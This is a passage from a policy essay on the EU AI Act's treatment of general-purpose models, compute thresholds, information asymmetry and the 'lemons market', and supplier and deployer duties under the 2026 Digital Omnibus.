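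Most plausibly, experts and campaigners helped put the subject on the agenda in 2021 and 2022, and ChatGPT then made it politically urgent. How much TFS contributed to the earlier work is unknown. Boine and Rolnick credit "academics and interest groups" with alerting lawmakers as the Council's debates began, a description that fits the submissions from Cambridge and FLI at least as well as it fits the TFS paper.

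### The 2023 blueprint

TFS published *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown* on 27 September 2023, during the final negotiations. By then it had a detailed alternative to rules based on purpose. It proposed separating models from the products built on them and grading the duties in three tiers:

| Tier | Estimated providers in 2023 | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI systems | More than 400 | Smallest set |
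| Type-I general-purpose models | About 14 | Larger set |
| Type-II models (cutting-edge) | About 10 | Full set |

Six companies appeared in both model tiers, so the estimates imply about 18 model developers. The estimates supported TFS's case for proportionality, since the heaviest duties would fall on about ten companies and hundreds of smaller ones would have light obligations. The tiered approach was also a retreat from the October 2022 letter, whose signatories had wanted the full high-risk requirements to apply to every general-purpose system.

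The model tiers were based on the generality of a model's capabilities, which TFS considered a good predictor of risk. Because generality is hard to measure, TFS suggested using training compute as a stand-in until better measures existed. Developers know in advance how much compute they will use, since it is a major part of their costs.

The method's weakness is that compute measures an input to a model rather than its abilities. Better training techniques can produce the same abilities with fewer operations, and a fixed threshold will then miss dangerous models. It may also catch large models that pose little danger. Gstrein and colleagues considered the 10^25 figure "overly precise" compared with the vague criteria around it. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, called the mechanism imperfect but the best available, and warned that the requirements for the largest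 models could be out of date before they took effect.

The final Act resembles the blueprint quite closely. Both separate models from systems, reserve the heaviest duties for the most capable models, and use compute to identify them. But compute thresholds were already being discussed, and a month after the blueprint appeared, the United States adopted one of 10^26 operations in an executive order. Any credit TFS deserves for the similarities belongs to its work in 2023, since the surviving passages of the 2021 paper contain no precursor to the tiers or the use of compute.

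### How the Act can adapt

The AI Act adopted in 2024 addresses TFS's complaint about speed fairly well in its rules for models. The Commission can change the compute threshold or add other benchmarks without a new law if neither Parliament nor the Council objects. It can also designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk, using criteria such as the number of registered business users. Codes of practice set out the detailed methods of compliance, and the AI Office can have them revised as the technology changes. In 2025, TFS recommended five improvements to the third draft of the code for general-purpose models.

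The high-risk list is less flexible. The Commission must consider every year whether to amend it, but this duty was already in the 2021 proposal, so it was not a response to TFS. Lawmakers extended the yearly check to the list of banned practices. Clarke and colleagues wanted the Commission to be able to add uses outside the eight areas, but it still cannot. By August 2028, and every four years after that, it must report on whether new areas are needed, but adding one would take a new law. Lawmakers also moved the definition of AI from an annex, which the Commission could have updated, into the main text. Gstrein and colleagues think this made the Act more legitimate but less future-proof.

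These rules will be hard to apply to AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. Boine and Rolnick gave the early example of ACT-1, a system that could act on a request to find a house for four people in Houston. The user gives an agent a new purpose with each instruction, so its risks are even harder to judge from the provider's description than a chatbot's are. The duties on the underlying model apply regardless of purpose, but whether the agent itself is high-risk still depends largely on what its provider intended.

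The Act deals only partly with "macro-implications". Its definition of systemic risk comes closest to TFS's concern, since it includes negative effects on "society as a whole". However, the risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the definition would probably not cover ten thousand firms using ordinary models to replace junior clerks.

In 2021, The Future Society thought the Act could not deal with the speed of change, but in its January 2024 statement it said that the Act "strategically future-proofs governance". It based this judgement more on the new institutions than on any change to the concept of intended purpose, which remains in place for high-risk systems.

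## Information gaps and who should carry the regulatory burden

The Future Society (TFS)'s third recommendation was to avoid a "lemons market", in which poor products drive out good ones because buyers cannot judge quality. TFS wanted the Act to ensure transparency and "to keep the regulatory burden onto those with the most information available" (p. 7, quoted in the Utrecht literature note). The quoted passage contains no specific measure, such as a test, a label or a disclosure requirement for sellers.

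The word "keep" suggests that TFS was partly defending the 2021 proposal, which already placed nearly all duties on providers. This reading fits the October 2022 letter, in which TFS and its co-signatories wanted duties to fall on the developers of general-purpose systems, the parties furthest from the final user.

### How a lemons market works

The economist George Akerlof described the problem in "The Market for 'Lemons'", a 1970 paper that used second-hand cars as its main example. The seller knows whether a car is a lemon (American slang for a bad car) but the buyer does not, so good and bad cars fetch the same price. Owners of good cars find that price too low and keep their cars. The average quality of the cars on sale then falls, and so does the price.

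The following illustration uses invented numbers. Half of the AI systems on sale are good and half are poor:

| | Worth to a buyer | Cost to make |
|---|---|---|
| Good system | 100 | 80 |
| Poor system | 40 | 20 |

A buyer who cannot tell them apart will offer at most the average value:

½ × 100 + ½ × 40 = 70

A good system costs 80 to make, so its provider leaves the market. Buyers then realise that only poor systems remain and offer no more than 40. Buyers and sellers together lose the gain of 20 that each sale of a good system would have brought them.

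Whether good systems return to the market depends on who has to prove their quality. If the provider can prove it for 10, a good system costs 90 in total and can sell for up to 100. If each buyer must instead spend 30 on a check, the buyer will pay at most 70 for a system that passes, which is less than the 80 it costs to make. In practice the difference may be larger, because a provider can test a product once and show the results to every customer.

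This is a good economic argument for TFS's principle, but it holds only if proof costs less than 20, the difference between what a good system is worth and what it costs to make. If the law makes proof more expensive than that, the law itself will drive good systems out of the market.

Markets can sometimes solve the problem without regulation. Akerlof pointed to guarantees and brand names, and buyers of AI can also run trials. An employer can learn from a trial whether a screening program is fast and easy to use, but not whether it rejects good applicants, because the employer never finds out how those applicants would have performed. TFS's concern is most plausible for faults like this, which buyers can't detect.

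A more serious difficulty is that Akerlof's argument is about protecting buyers, whereas much of the AI Act is meant to protect other people. An employer may know that a cheap screening program is biased against older applicants and buy it anyway, because the applicants bear most of the harm. Transparency towards buyers doesn't help those applicants. They need minimum requirements that apply whatever the buyer wants, and a way to complain.

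In *Regulating AI in Europe*, an expert opinion for the Ada Lovelace Institute, the legal scholar Lilian Edwards (2022) objected that the 2021 proposal gave the people affected by AI no rights and almost no role. She suggested a right to complain about any AI system, and an EU ombudsman who would group complaints and pass them to regulators. The final Act lets anyone complain to a national authority and gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions, but it does not create an ombudsman.

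### Who has the most information?

Edwards agrees that product safety law should place most duties on dishwasher manufacturers, who know best how to make their machines safe. She argues that this approach suits AI badly because how a customer adapts and uses a system may matter as much as how the provider built it. For example, only the organisation using a system can ensure that a competent person oversees its decisions. She also cites UK disputes over Uber's use of facial recognition to verify drivers' identities, to show how a company's use of such a system can disadvantage workers of colour.

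The deployer therefore knows things that the provider does not, but it may know very little about what it has bought. In one of Edwards's examples, an academic publishes a training algorithm, a start-up uses it to train a model, a cloud company builds the model into a paid service, and a government department buys the service to deal with the public. The system may become high-risk only at this last step, and the department may have no access to the model or its training data, no technical staff to assess the system and no legal right to change it.

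Newer products divide the information further. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, describes an AI financial adviser that coordinates separate agents for data analysis, trading, execution and risk, each of which may run on a different model. Together, the agents can behave in ways that none does alone, so no supplier knows the risks of the whole system. An agent may also call on a search engine while running, and the search company may not know it has become part of a high-risk system.

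In such cases, a rule that assigns duties to whoever already has the information doesn't settle who is responsible, because nobody has the information until someone tests the complete system. The rule could also discourage developers from studying their models, since a developer that examined how its model treats job applicants would take on duties that a competitor that hadn't done so would avoid. A better version of TFS's principle would place each duty on whoever can most easily discover and correct the problem. That is often the provider, but for human oversight it is the deployer.

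### Can buyers trust a provider's own assessment?

Proof of quality helps buyers only if providers of poor systems cannot offer the same proof. The final Act kept self-assessment for most of the listed high-risk areas. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the text of the Digital Omnibus, confirms that, among those areas, outside assessors still have a role only for biometric systems. AI in regulated products such as medical devices follows the procedures for those products, which often involve an outside body.

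The earlier illustration shows what can go wrong. The provider of a poor system earns up to 20 by selling it honestly for 40. If it spends 10 on paperwork and passes the system off as good, it can sell it for 100 and earn 70. A false declaration therefore gains it 50 per sale, and it will be honest for financial reasons only if

chance of being caught × penalty per sale > 50

If the authorities catch one false declaration in ten, the penalty has to exceed 500, or five times the price of the system.

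The Act's fines are far below this level for a small company. For most breaches of the high-risk rules, small and medium-sized firms face a maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of annual turnover, whichever is lower, and the Omnibus extended this concession to somewhat larger "small mid-cap" companies. If a firm sells only this product, 3% of turnover is 3 for every system sold at 100. That fine would not be a deterrent here even if detection were certain. A large company risks more because the percentage applies to its whole turnover, not just sales of the faulty product. For small companies, deterrence has to come mainly from the threat of having to withdraw the product or of losing customers' trust.

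Edwards also doubted self-assessment, citing the poor record of self-regulation in online privacy. She wanted accredited outsiders to examine high-risk systems before sale unless later audits could protect people equally well, though she acknowledged that outside certification would add to costs. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *An EU AI Act that works for people and society* (2023) proposed outside assessment of foundation models before release and would have required developers to prove that their models were safe. Outside assessment makes it harder for providers to make false claims, and in the illustration it would be worth paying for if it cost less than 20. However, assessors who depend on providers for their fees may have reasons to be lenient.

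A declaration also means little unless providers measure their products against the same standard. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the standards on high-risk AI. They published the first, on quality management, in October 2026. It concerns how a provider organises its work more than how well the product performs. The others are still in development.

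### The dispute over duties upstream

Edwards criticised the Council's first draft, which exempted the developers of general-purpose systems. She argued that a company using such a system for a high-risk purpose would almost certainly have no right to see the training or testing data and no power to compel changes. The company could try to obtain both by contract, but she thought this "highly unlikely" to succeed, especially in a long chain of suppliers. The exemption would cover companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which control the models and have the resources to test and modify them.

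Edwards proposed that developers and deployers share responsibility, rather than moving every duty to developers. Each duty would fall on whoever has the legal or practical power to act at the time. As a first step, she wanted deployers that use a general-purpose system in a high-risk area to have mandatory access to training or testing data. Her proposal deals with the division of knowledge between developers and deployers better than TFS's principle does. But each party can blame the other, and a regulator then has to work out who controlled what.

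BSA (2022), a trade association for business software companies, and nine other industry associations took the opposite position in a statement of 27 September 2022, urging the EU to leave general-purpose AI out of the Act. They argued that including it would overturn the Act's risk-based approach and place "virtually impossible and retroactive obligations" on low-risk AI. They also expected its inclusion to damage open-source development and discourage companies from adopting AI.

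The objection about impossible obligations is partly valid for requirements that depend on a particular use, but it doesn't justify letting the developer withhold what it knows, such as where the training data came from and where the model tends to fail. The open-source objection is also reasonable for volunteers who publish code for free and have no customers to pay for compliance.

Industry and TFS made opposite predictions about the adoption of AI. Industry expected the rules to discourage buyers, whereas the lemons argument implies that buyers hold back when they cannot trust what is on sale. Either could be right, depending on whether proving that a product is trustworthy costs more than the proof is worth. In November 2023, DOT Europe's *AI Act* (2023), another joint industry statement, repeated the associations' general position that the law should regulate uses according to risk and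 not types of technology.

### Who owes what in late 2026

The final Act is a compromise. The company that provides a high-risk system keeps the legal duties for it, but the company's suppliers have to help it comply.

| | 2021 proposal | Final Act (2024) | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developers, towards firms building on their models | No specific duty | Documentation of the model's abilities and limits | In force |
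| Suppliers, towards providers of high-risk systems | No binding duty | Written agreement on information, access and help | Fines added; applies from December 2027 |
| Deployers of high-risk systems | Follow instructions, monitor, keep logs | Also assign competent overseers and inform the people affected; some must assess effects on rights | Applies from December 2027 |
| Public database | Providers register systems in the listed areas | Public bodies also register their use of most such systems | Shorter entries for systems exempted by their providers |

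The December 2027 date applies only to the listed areas. For now, model developers must give documents to companies whose own duties for high-risk systems have not begun. Developers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The database could give buyers some of the transparency that TFS wanted, since entries for most high-risk systems include the instructions for use, which must state the expected accuracy and known risks. Entries on policing and migration are not public. The Act also lets a provider decide that a system in a listed area is not high-risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must still register the system, but since the Omnibus it no longer has to publish a summary of its reasons. Buyers, unlike authorities, cannot demand the full assessment.

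The Omnibus moved closer to TFS's position on suppliers. When a company turns an existing AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must now supply adequate technical documentation, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and give targeted access for testing. This is less than Edwards wanted, because it does not guarantee access to the training data. Breaching these duties, or the duty to make a written agreement, can now lead to fines on the same scale as breaching other high-risk rules. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing, notes that the stricter duties first appeared in the final negotiations and had not been part of any institution's earlier position.

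The cooperation duties in the 2024 text must already have covered providers of general-purpose models, because excluding these models from the open-source exemption would otherwise have made no sense. The new text adds "AI model" to the list of things covered by written agreements, and MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* described the change as extending the duties to these providers. The fines are probably the more important change.

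An original provider can still avoid its duties by clearly stating that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. This may be reasonable for a small developer that never intended such a use, but it also lets a large supplier withhold information by adding a sentence to its terms. The exception does not appear in the separate rule on written agreements, so a company that knowingly supplies a model for a high-risk product cannot rely on it there.

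Schnurr warns that suppliers may refuse to serve high-risk fields such as medicine if they find the duties too uncertain or too heavy. The concern is fair, although his paper belongs to a series that received support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, which have an interest in light duties. The law does not specify exactly what a supplier must share, and the supplier may have trade secrets to protect. It is also hard to see how the rule would work for open-source models, since anyone can download them and the developer may never learn who needs an agreement.

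Smaller companies have the opposite fear, that powerful business partners will use contracts to pass compliance work on to them. KIBV (2026), a German AI industry association, asked lawmakers in March to prevent this. Parliament's 2023 text would have protected small firms from larger firms' unfair terms, but the final Act left that protection out. The AI Office may recommend voluntary model terms for contracts. A start-up that depends on a large developer's model will therefore have a legal claim to the information it needs to comply, but little bargaining power if the developer disagrees about how much it needs.
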